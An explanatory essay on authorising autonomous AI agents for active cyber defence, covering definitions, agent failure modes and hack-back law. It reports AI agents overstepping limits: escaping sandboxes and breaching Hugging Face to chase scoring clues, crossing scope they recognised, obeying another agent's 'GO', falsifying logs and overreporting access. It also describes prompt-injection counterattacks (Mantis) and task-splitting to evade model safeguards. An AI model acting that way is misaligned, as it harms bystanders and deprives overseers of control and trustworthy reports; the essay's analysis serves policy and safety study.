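# Should autonomous AI agents be authorised to conduct active cyber defence?

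## What active cyber defence is and what an AI agent could be allowed to do

Active cyber defence means protecting a computer network by acting outside it, for instance by tracing an attack to its source and then breaking into the attacking machine or shutting it down. States do this, and a few companies have tried it. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one, can now carry out much of the technical work. They work faster than people, which is the main argument for letting them act against an attacker without a human deciding each step.

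### Definitions and rival uses

Part of the disagreement is over terminology. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Why a Common Lexicon for Cyber Operations Matters*, a lawyer with two decades of government policy work blames unclear terms for some of the lack of progress in the United States. Policymakers conflate "active defense", "hack back" and "offensive cyber operations", and then hold parallel debates about different activities.

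The CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, bases its glossary on the one in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding 2017 restatement by international law experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The CCDCOE defines passive cyber defence as detecting and blocking attacks without launching any operation against their source, typically with firewalls, software patches and antivirus programs. Active cyber defence consists of measures that reach outside the defended network. One type is hack-back, which is action against an identified source of an attack, usually to stop the attack or to gather technical evidence of who is behind it. In practice, hack-back means entering or disrupting a computer without its owner's permission.

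Organisations use the term differently. The services in the British National Cyber Security Centre's *Active Cyber Defence* programme check organisations' email settings, find common faults in public-sector websites and stop users from reaching malicious domains. They do not involve breaking into anyone's systems. The European Union's NIS2 Directive on network security asks member states to promote "active cyber protection" with tools inside and outside the victim's network, but excludes offensive measures. The SANS Institute, an American security training body, uses the term more narrowly, to mean analysts watching for and responding to threats only inside their own network.

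The term "active defence" came from the US military, where it meant limited counterattacks to deny the enemy a contested area. Both sides can see roughly where that area is on land, but there is no agreement on its boundaries in a computer network. SANS limits it to the defender's own machines, while others include the attacker's. Denning and Strawser's *Active Cyber Defense* notes that people often take the term to mean aggressive action against the source of an attack and equate it with offensive strikes. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report by the George Washington University Center for Cyber and Homeland Security on what private companies may do, rejects that equation. It applies the term to everything between passive defence and offence, including sanctions and indictments, but excludes hacking back.

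These definitions differ widely in how they classify a honeypot, a decoy system inside the defender's own network that lures intruders. The CCDCOE's definition makes it passive defence, because active defence begins at the network's edge. The 2016 report classes it as active defence, and Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* lists it as one of eight "hack back" tactics. The CCDCOE's line is the most useful of the three for deciding what to permit, because crossing the network's edge involves other people's property and, often, another state's territory.

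Operations can also be sorted by their purpose or by their effects. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security uses purpose to distinguish a "rescue mission" to recover stolen data from hack-back, because the defender does not mean to inflict damage. Earlier, though, the same report lists retrieving stolen data as an example of hacking back. The lawyer at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy drops the words "offensive" and "defensive" and asks what an operation does, remotely and without consent, to someone else's devices, data or communications. That test suits software better because a person can tell an agent to delete nothing outside a named list of machines, then check the logs. A defensive motive is much harder to write as a rule or to verify.

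### Five kinds of action

Suppose ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key, is spreading through the computers of a hospital in state A. The attackers control it from a server in state B that they hijacked. The server also holds the patient records of a clinic that has no part in the attack. At first the hospital can see only the server's network address.

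Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) write in *Cyber Offense* that sophisticated attackers routinely run their operations through compromised corporate servers, cloud services, academic networks and personal devices. A computer that attackers use this way to direct infected machines is called a command server.

An agent defending the hospital might start by blocking the attack. It could cut infected computers off from the rest, refuse all traffic to and from the server in state B, and repair damaged files. All of this happens on the hospital's own machines, and much of it has been automatic for years. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja notes that some intrusion prevention systems can already identify malicious activity, block it and sometimes undo the harm.

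The agent might also set decoys and traps inside the hospital's network, such as honeypots, false patient files, or "tarpits" that slow an intruder down. These waste the attackers' time and help the defender learn how they work. Most such devices stay in the network, but some operate outside it. A beacon is code in a file that can report back on the systems the file passes through after a thief copies it. Aspen Digital also describes booby traps that wipe the memory of a computer that has taken the victim's data. If the hospital's attackers copied a booby-trapped file to the server in state B, it would go off on the same server as the clinic's records. The trap's effect therefore counts as destruction of an outside system, wherever the defender set it.

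An agent with broader authority could enter the outside machine to collect information. On the server in state B, it might find the decryption keys, a list of other victims, or traces of the people in control. The best-known private case is Google's response to a 2009 break-in, in which the intruders went after its source code and the accounts of users whom the Chinese government considered dissidents. Google's staff traced the intruders to a command server in Taiwan and learned that at least 30 other companies were targets. According to the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, it remains unclear exactly how Google's staff got into the server. Collecting information is an intrusion even though it can leave the machine working exactly as before. In the hospital's case, searching the disk could expose the clinic's patient files to yet another outsider.

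The next measure is removing malicious software from outside machines. The agent would delete the attackers' control program from the server and leave everything else alone. Of all the measures that alter someone else's computer, this one looks the most helpful to the owner, although the owner has not asked for it. Defenders sometimes stop short of it. In 2015 American and British authorities and several companies broke up Dridex, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal bank credentials from thousands of organisations in 27 countries. They redirected the criminals' commands to a "sinkhole", a server run by a security foundation, and American law enforcement first obtained a court order. But they left the malware for the computers' owners to remove, and the machines stayed open to reinfection. Removing it would have closed that gap, but it would also have meant changing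 software on a great many other people's computers.

Finally, the agent might disrupt or destroy the attackers' systems by flooding the server with traffic, locking its users out or wiping it. In an early private example from 1999, Conxion, which hosted the World Trade Organization's servers, flooded the source of a denial-of-service attack by sending the traffic back to it. Knocking out the server in state B might break the attackers' hold on the hospital, but it would also cut the clinic off from the records stored there.

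The actions are ordered by reach, which only roughly matches the harm they do. A clumsy deletion could cripple a server that a short flood of traffic would only slow. These distinctions are finer than the ones governments tend to draw. A US presidential memorandum of August 2026, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) summarises, has two categories. "Cyber surveillance operations" are covert entries into foreign systems to collect intelligence or prepare for later operations. "Cyber effects operations" range from manipulating a system to destroying it. Because the first, milder category includes preparation, an operation to gather information can also leave behind access for later disruption. The second appears to cover both deleting one malicious program and wiping a disk. Whoever instructs an agent would need to treat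 these two actions separately, since allowing it to delete a program is no reason to let it wipe a disk.

### Autonomy as control in advance

The legal literature on cyber operations uses "autonomous" to describe systems that remain under their owner's control. Tim McFarland, who has written on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, calls a system autonomous if it can behave as its operator wants, or achieve goals the operator gave it earlier, without needing continuing instructions from outside. Haataja adopts this approach and concludes that autonomy is a form of control that people exercise before they switch the system on instead of while it runs.

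This definition does not depend on the technique, so a firewall that follows fixed rules and a system that learns are both autonomous in what they do. Autonomy also comes in degrees. One function of a system may run by itself while another waits for a person, and a system may act alone only when it has lost contact with its operators. A NATO research group designed, on paper, a defensive agent for a drone that comes under cyber attack while its communications are down. The agent must find and defeat the hostile code unaided.

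However, how much people decide in advance varies widely. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It had to work on computers with no outside connection, so its makers wrote every function into the code beforehand, using precise knowledge of the plant's equipment. Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, made more of its own decisions. Once the contest began, no person could intervene, and the program selected which of its own flaws to repair, which rivals to attack and what to attack them with. An AI agent can have even more latitude. Its operators give it a goal and some boundaries, and it works out the steps.

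Haataja insists that such systems remain tools because human beings set the goal and decide to use them. This is a sound basis for holding those people responsible, but a weaker account of what they can foresee. Haataja accepts that a system that develops its own strategy is more likely to behave unpredictably than one that follows steps its makers have tested. Human control in advance covered nearly every move Stuxnet made, but it may cover little more than an agent's objective and the list of things it is forbidden to do.

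The remaining question is what part people play once an attack is under way. Under per-operation approval, a named human must authorise each operation before it starts. An officer would look at the evidence about the server in state B and decide whether to let the agent enter it. A looser arrangement lets the agent begin by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The operation goes ahead unless that person stops it, so the safeguard depends on how much time they have. Haataja points out that the speed of these systems makes it difficult for anyone to step in when the software goes wrong. If the agent needs two seconds to wipe the server, the person has almost no chance to interrupt it. Under advance approval, people only set the rules, and the system acts whenever it finds the conditions met. Engineers often describe these three arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of"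 the loop.

Even when an officer has to approve each operation, the agent may still make hundreds of choices within it about which files to open, which accounts to use and when to stop. How much is left to the agent depends on how specific the approval is. "Stop the attack on the hospital" leaves it nearly everything, while "copy the decryption keys from this server, open no other files, and leave within ten minutes" leaves it much less. The same problem arises with human contractors. Vetted companies are to carry out operations for the US government under the August 2026 memorandum, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy asks how much discretion a company will have within an operation that officials have approved.

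### Who acts, how, and against whose machine

Whether to authorise autonomous agents is therefore several questions, and the answer to one does not fix the others.

The law treats the hospital, a security company it hires and an agency of state A differently. US law, for example, bars private parties from entering other people's computers without authorisation, while international law allows states, in some circumstances, to take countermeasures against another state's wrongdoing. Companies that act for a government, as under the American programme, share features of both private parties and states.

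It matters who owns the machine the agent touches. It might belong to the attackers, to someone whose machine they have hijacked, or to a cloud provider with many customers on the same hardware. An agent may have trouble noticing when it moves from one owner's machine to another's. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an attacker who has taken over a switch or server inside the victim's network. An agent scanning that network may treat the compromised device as one more system to query. If it continues from there to outside computers that the attacker is using, it has crossed a legal boundary, even though the traffic may look like any other connection.

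Proposals also differ in the kind of action they allow and the degree of human involvement they require. Few people object to advance approval for blocking, and the NCSC aimed from the start to deal with many attacks on Britain "in a relatively automated way". Advance approval for entering the server in state B is more controversial. One proposal might let the hospital's own agent delete the attackers' program from any server it identifies as the source. Another might let a government AI agent copy the decryption keys from this one server once a named officer has agreed. Both would authorise an AI agent to conduct active cyber defence, but a person could reasonably accept the second and reject the first.

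## How an autonomous defender works and how it fails

Both proposals depend on the agent judging correctly several times before it acts on the server in state B. It has to notice the attack, work out what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and check the result. Engineers call this a loop because the check is the starting point for the next round. Each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake can cause errors in all the later steps.

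### From detection to action

The hospital's agent begins by reading records of network traffic, logins and file changes, along with warnings from antivirus programs. These records have gaps, and an intruder who controls a computer may be able to alter what it logs. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, used a language model to read such records when intruders entered its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model separated security signals from routine activity, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in.

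Next, the agent has to turn the records into a claim, such as "this is ransomware, and its operators control it from this address". It compares the records with known attacks and with outside information about the address. It may be nearly certain that the hospital's computers are exchanging data with the server in state B, but much less certain who owns the server, and methods of identifying a source have their own error rates. If the agent carries only the label "hostile server" into the next step, it loses that doubt and has no reason there to be cautious.

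To choose a response, the agent needs the classification, a list of permitted actions and a goal. If the goal is worded loosely, such as "stop the traffic", the agent could meet it by blocking the server, deleting the attackers' program or wiping the disk. If it ranks these options by how surely they stop the traffic, it might well choose wiping. It will not count the loss of the clinic's patient records against that choice unless someone has told it to weigh harm to others.

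The agent also needs up-to-date information about the target when it acts. The attackers who broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived virtual computers, and their control system moved itself between public services. An address the attackers were using when the agent chose its response may belong to another customer of the same cloud company a few minutes later.

Finally, the agent checks whether the response worked. If the server stops communicating, the attackers may have lost control of the hospital's machines, or they may have moved to another server. The agent can see the hospital's network but not the clinic's, so a response that destroyed the clinic's records could look like a complete success. If the agent wrongly concludes that the response failed, it may repeat the process with a stronger one.

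If an agent gets each of the first four steps right 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right only about 81 per cent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent. For example, a check that uses the same logs as the original observation will tend to confirm the original error.

### Four designs since 2016

Early systems faced a much easier version of this problem. Mayhem won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge against six other automatic systems, on a closed network running programs the organisers had written for it. Every opponent was a legitimate target and there were no bystanders, so Mayhem never had to determine whose machine it was attacking. A few days later it competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, had entrants find and repair flaws in open-source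 software and did not include attacks on opponents.

The NATO research group published its design for a drone's defensive agent as a reference architecture in 2019. The design has separate functions for sensing, planning and acting, and adds learning and negotiation with other agents. There was no working program to test at the time, but an international working group has since continued the design work and built a prototype.

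In 2017 DARPA invited proposals for agents that would work outside the defender's own network. The programme, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), targeted botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control together. The agents were to find infected networks, enter them through known software flaws and neutralise the malware with as few side effects as possible. The owners would not have to do anything, or even know. DARPA has published little about the testing, so HACCS is better evidence of what a government wanted from such agents than of how well they work.

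Outsiders can examine Mantis much more closely. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents it as a defence against attackers that are themselves AI agents. Mantis places decoy services with obvious weaknesses beside the real ones. When a visitor exploits a decoy, Mantis treats this as proof of hostile intent and adds text to the decoy's reply. A human would not notice the text, but the attacking model reads it and may obey it. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can treat data as instructions. In the milder version, the text sends the attacking agent through an endless series of fake folders, which wastes its time and runs up its owner's costs. In the aggressive version, the text leads the agent to give the defender control of the machine it is working from.

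Pasquini and his co-authors tested Mantis against three publicly available attack agents on three practice machines that a training site rates "very easy", running each combination ten times. The agents broke in on most runs without Mantis, but on fewer than 3 per cent with it. Mantis worked as intended in about 95 per cent of the runs that used it. Easy targets were a sensible choice because an attacker is harder to distract when a real weakness is within quick reach, and the agents of the time often failed on difficult machines anyway.

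The tests ran in isolated environments with models from 2024. Pasquini and colleagues accept that attackers who know about the decoys can tell their agents to avoid them, or can confine the agents so tightly that a counterattack reaches nothing of value. The researchers also gave each attacking agent its own machine, whereas Mantis takes over whichever computer the agent is using. If the agent were running on the hijacked server in state B, Mantis would break into the machine that holds the clinic's records.

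### The case for speed

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented example so far of how fast an automated attack can move. It came from AI agents that OpenAI was testing, although Hugging Face did not know this at the time. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first action that investigators recovered at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Ninety-three minutes later, the agents were running commands with full control of a machine outside OpenAI. Over about four and a half days, they carried out 17,613 recorded actions, an average of nearly three a minute.

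*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the decisive stage. At about 04:40 on Saturday 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. By about 16:00 another could run its own commands there, and by early the next morning the agents had spread through much more of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

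AI also made the defence faster. Hugging Face used language models to go through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. Its staff first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines.

These figures are strong evidence against asking a person to approve every command. An officer who had to answer three requests a minute for four days would soon be approving them without reading them. The case against requiring approval for each operation is weaker, because eleven hours passed between the first stolen file and the first command on Hugging Face's servers. That is enough time for an officer to decide whether an agent should enter a particular outside machine.

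Hugging Face also lost time earlier in the loop, before anyone could have chosen a response. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI missed chances as well. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

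The measures that ended the intrusion were also ordinary. Hugging Face closed the flaws, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a machine they had been using as a base. One of Modal's customers, whom the agents had also hacked, was renting that machine. If Hugging Face had used an autonomous agent to strike back at the base, the agent would have broken into another victim's computer.

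Much the same is true of the hospital. Speed matters most for cutting the attackers' link, and blocking the server in state B at the hospital's own boundary does that as quickly as wiping the server would. Entering the server could give the agent very valuable information, but this could usually wait an hour. The main exception is when the attackers are about to delete the decryption keys or move elsewhere, and a defender will seldom know when that is the case.

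### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a state's hackers leaving most of an operation to an AI system. It had detected the campaign that September and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

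The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They connected it to well-known open-source tools for testing network security, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular. People set the objectives and rough limits. The system then surveyed the targets, exploited weaknesses, moved from machine to machine and collected data. So an agent can already perform most of the technical steps that active defence would require, against real organisations and with widely available tools.

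The operators had split the intrusion campaign into thousands of small tasks, each of which looked like routine work by someone protecting their own network. A model given only its current task cannot verify what that task is for, so someone able to describe an attack as defence could use a hospital's defensive agent in the same way.

According to Irregular, the model also regularly reported access it did not have and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were important, which slowed the campaign. These errors occurred in the last step of the loop, where the agent assesses its own work.

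Such errors matter more for a defender than for a spy, who loses only a little time when a password fails. If the hospital's agent falsely reports that it has confirmed the attackers own the server in state B, the next action may hit the clinic. Models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may now make fewer false claims, but someone still has to measure how often they make them before relying on an agent's reports.

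### Whether agents keep to their orders

An agent can also understand its instructions and still exceed them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to find out what its models could do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions, set up a shared message board and began to look for help on other organisations' systems.

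Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

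The agents seem to have wanted good marks. Many had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, but they believed that OpenAI would check how they had obtained it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about the scoring program. No such check existed, so they could have submitted the answer they had and received full marks. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 were interested in task solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 wrote about helping other agents.

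Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that it was leaving the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. Others had odd scruples. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it thought this would be manipulating a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

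METR's percentages are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and the researchers had no time to check the motive labels in detail. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions except what it notes in the text. But the central finding does not depend on exact counts, because the agents' own words show them identifying a limit and then crossing it.

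How far this applies to a defending agent is harder to judge, because OpenAI was testing offensive skill with reduced safeguards, and most of the agents ran on a model it never intended to release. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. A hospital using a normal commercial product might therefore see very little of this behaviour.

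A normal commercial product would probably refuse to break into a server. Filters that blocked Hugging Face from analysing its own logs would also block an agent from hacking back, so whoever built such an agent would have to loosen them. The agent could also be given an impossible task. Suppose an officer tells it to copy the decryption keys from a server in state B, and the keys are not there. An agent that behaved like those in ExploitGym would keep looking, perhaps on the next machine that the server connects to. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It is now training its models to recognise such tasks and stop. For a defending agent, instructions on when to give up may matter as much as the list of permitted targets. Technical restrictions can back up these instructions, although the agents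 of July 2026 broke through several such restrictions.

OpenAI has also tightened its rules for stopping its own agents. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of an alert that it was a false alarm. That is still a long time if the agent is already inside someone else's server. The company eventually wants the shutdown to be fully automatic. This is a much safer use of machine speed than a counterattack, because a mistaken shutdown interrupts only OpenAI's own work.

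More cases came to light in September. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, behaviour closer to spam than to hacking. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites in unexpected ways. The company said they had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or altered its data (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, ABC News, 2026).

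On the same day, Transluce, an independent AI research lab, reported a more serious incident in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI attempted a crude hack of a website belonging to the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude into government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

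Such incidents make it harder for everyone else to classify suspicious activity. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at other federal agencies and several state governments, and could not clearly trace some of it to OpenAI. A defending agent at one of those agencies would have seen an unknown program probing its website, and could not easily have told whether it came from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or an American company's test that had got out of control.

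### Feeding false evidence to a defender

An attacker who expects an automatic response can try to steer it, for example by manipulating what the agent observes. Attackers already work through other people's machines, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs. Someone who wanted the clinic's records destroyed could attack the hospital from the clinic's server to provoke the hospital's agent into destroying them. Advance approval adds to this danger because anyone who learns its conditions can try to make an innocent party appear to meet them.

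Attackers can also manipulate the agent by planting text for it to read. Mantis does this to attacking agents, and a defending agent built on a language model has the same weakness. Even inside the hospital, the agent reads file names, messages and log entries that an intruder may have written. Once it enters the server in state B, almost everything it reads comes from a machine the attackers control. Active defence therefore exposes an agent to far more manipulation than blocking does, when its mistakes can do the most damage to others.

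The agents of July 2026 readily accepted direction from strangers. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had not asked for that. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a deadline of six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no human had authorised anything. An attacker who could imitate another agent's message might get a defending agent to do the same.

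Some of the agents tried to solve this problem with cryptographic signatures, which let a reader confirm who wrote a message. METR counted at least 19 agents that published signing keys and 429 signed messages. But it also found an agent that considered verifying a signature and then appears to have trusted it without doing so. Even a valid signature proved only that two messages came from the same agent. To prove that the agent had authority to give orders, the signature would have to lead back to a person who had that authority.

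The records that people rely on afterwards can also be false. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to deceive the scoring program rather than human readers, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An officer who reviews what the hospital's agent did in state B needs a log that neither the agent nor an intruder can change.

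Having another AI system review the agent's work helps less than one might hope. In one episode that METR examined, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a different agent look again, and that agent suggested the first summary might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR saw no evidence that either reviewer was lying. Both had largely accepted the account given by the agent under review. A better check on the hospital's agent would use information that the agent did not collect itself, such as what the hosting company says about who rents the server.

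## The argument over letting private companies hack back

If the hospital is in the United States, federal law forbids it to send an agent into the server in state B, however good its evidence about that server. Lawyers and security companies have argued since the late 1990s about whether the law should change, and nearly all of them had human defenders in mind.

### What the law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to send it a program or command meant to cause damage. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the intruder's motive makes no difference. A victim who copies back stolen files, floods a server or plants malware on it commits the same offence as a criminal would. Anyone who suffers a loss can also sue, including an innocent company whose machine the attackers hijacked. The Act exempts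 the authorised work of law enforcement agencies, and the US government relies on that exemption for the contractors in its August 2026 programme.

In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not in itself a crime. The ruling is little help to a hospital that has no account on the server in state B. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets organisations monitor their own networks and run defensive measures there, but it does not cover operations against an attacker's machines.

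Most defensive acts are therefore lawful within the defender's own network. A company may run honeypots, or lure fraudsters to a fake payment page and record the addresses they connect from. Acts that reach outside the network range from legally doubtful to clearly illegal. A hospital may lawfully plant a file that raises an alarm when an intruder opens it on the hospital's network, but if the file keeps reporting from the thief's computer, the hospital may be breaking both the CFAA and wiretapping law. Scanning someone else's network carries a similar risk. A legal analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Hacking Back* (2025) advises companies to use such methods only with government oversight or authorisation.

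*Cyber Security Active Defense* (2014) quotes a more relaxed lawyer, who thought that hacking back "technically violates the law" but that prosecution was unlikely. The lawyer may be right about how prosecutors behave, but a company can hardly write that into an agent's instructions, because prosecutors decide case by case, after the event, and an agent could repeat the same act hundreds of times before anyone looked at the first.

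Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise makes unauthorised access an offence, with no general exception for victims who pursue their attackers. The main exception is a warrant from a government minister, which can protect people acting for the state.

### Does a right of self-defence carry over to computers?

The ABA Journal's *How far should companies be allowed to go to hunt cyber attackers?* (2013) compares the problem to a burglary in which the thief hides your belongings in an unsuspecting neighbour's garage. You then have to decide whether to go in and take them back or call the police.

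Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, and Orin Kerr, a law professor who had prosecuted computer crime, debated hacking back on a law blog in 2012. Their posts appear in *The Hackback Debate* (2012), by Baker, Kerr and Volokh. Baker began with the finding that the tools attackers use to control infected computers are full of security flaws. A victim could exploit those flaws to reach the command server and perhaps the attacker's own machine.

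Baker argued that the CFAA never defines "authorization". The machine's owner can claim that only an owner may authorise access, but the victim can reply that the data on it is stolen and that a victim may follow stolen property. No court had settled the point, and American courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. Baker applied the argument even to a bystander's hijacked server. The bystander had already lost control of it, so a victim who only looked around would add little harm and might find evidence of hundreds of other break-ins. Baker accepted that "all bets are off" if the victim damaged the machine.

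Kerr thought Baker's theory was obviously wrong. The CFAA is a trespass law, and under trespass law the owner of a property decides who may enter. If a neighbour has your baseball glove, you may not break into everything the neighbour owns to get it back. Kerr added that the theory would let film and music companies search the computer of anyone they suspected of piracy.

Baker replied in *The Legality of Counterhacking* by citing the one related phrase that the Act defines. A person "exceeds authorized access" by using permitted access to obtain information they are "not entitled" to obtain. Baker inferred that rights over data matter as well as rights over machines, and that several people can hold different rights in one computer. Baker added that courts could exclude the music companies by requiring a higher standard of evidence, such as probable cause.

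Kerr had the better of this exchange. The definition Baker relied on applies to people who already have permission to use the computer, and the hospital has none. Kerr also showed that the comparison with physical property helps Baker less than he supposed, because the law does not let people break into a house to recover their belongings. Rescuers who enter without permission have to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Kerr suggested that Baker argue for that defence openly. Baker answered that federal law might not recognise it, and Kerr conceded that it was too uncertain for companies to rely on.

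Eugene Volokh, another law professor, made a stronger argument for victims. Federal law on assault does not mention self-defence, yet courts allow it, because judges assume that Congress legislates against a background of traditional defences. Defence of property is one of them, so it could apply to hacking too. Kerr replied that Congress had considered exceptions to the CFAA and written one only for government agencies. He could find only about 30 federal criminal cases that discussed defence of property, almost all about physical assault. Both agreed that no court had ruled on the defence in a hacking case.

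Volokh also saw that the comparison might fail because people may generally use only non-lethal force to protect property. Switching off a hijacked computer could kill someone if it belonged to a hospital, an airport or an emergency call centre. The defending hospital's agent may not know what else the server in state B is running, whereas a person who grabs a thief's arm can see what the force is doing.

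Necessity would be the hospital's best legal defence, since its patients' lives may be at stake. But the hospital would have to explain why blocking the server, restoring its files or calling the police was not enough. A court would also consider this defence only after the event, based on what one defendant knew and did, so it offers very little guidance to someone writing standing rules for an agent.

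### Proposals to change the law

The 2016 report *Into the Gray Zone* proposed a compromise. The Justice Department would publish a list of measures it would not prosecute, and Congress would make sure the law did not prohibit measures with a low or medium impact. Companies would need to work closely with the government on riskier operations, such as breaking up a botnet.

In *Private Sector Cyber Defense* (2017), Wyatt Hoffman and Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, used merchant shipping as a model. Shipowners had hired armed guards as piracy off Somalia grew, and industry codes and insurers' demands helped regulate the practice. They proposed similar principles for companies' active defence, including proportionate measures and accountability for harm. The comparison is weakened by the difficulty of identifying a cyberattacker, since a hospital under cyberattack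 can see only a network address, while a ship's guard can see which boat is approaching.

The most detailed proposal was the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would have exempted defenders from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for using beacons that report from stolen files, as long as the beacons did not destroy data, impair the attacker's computer or deliberately open a back door into it. It would also have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to gather information for identifying the attacker to the authorities, disrupting continuing attacks on their own network or improving their defences.

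The bill barred defenders from intentionally destroying other people's information, endangering public health or safety, or recklessly causing injury or financial loss. It also put certain government systems off limits. Defenders had to notify an FBI task force beforehand, naming the target and explaining how they would preserve evidence and avoid damage to intermediaries' machines. They had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but they did not need its approval. A two-year pilot scheme would have let them ask the FBI for comments in advance. Americans harmed by an operation could still sue. The defence against prosecution would have expired after two years.

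These limits would have ruled out most of what the hospital might want to do. The server in state B belongs to someone else, and the bill did not protect anyone who intentionally gained remote access to an intermediary's computer. But a defender who honestly believed the server belonged to the attackers might still have escaped prosecution. The rule would therefore have given defenders a reason not to investigate too closely who owned a machine before breaking into it.

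The *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019) repeated the text almost word for word and had 15 co-sponsors from both parties. The full House never voted on it.

More recent bills would revive the letter of marque, a government commission that once allowed private ships to attack and capture foreign ships. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters. According to a statement from Representative David Schweikert in The National (2026), the government has issued none since the War of 1812. In 1856 the Declaration of Paris abolished this practice, known as privateering, among the states that joined it.

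Rep. David Schweikert's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* would let the president commission private parties to use "all means reasonably necessary" against people involved in cybercrime abroad. They could seize people and property, and their targets could include foreign governments. His office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) calls these parties "licensed cyber operators", but the only safeguard the bill requires is a security bond in an amount the president chooses. The bill does not mention intermediaries' computers, records of operations or compensation. It went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and made no further progress.

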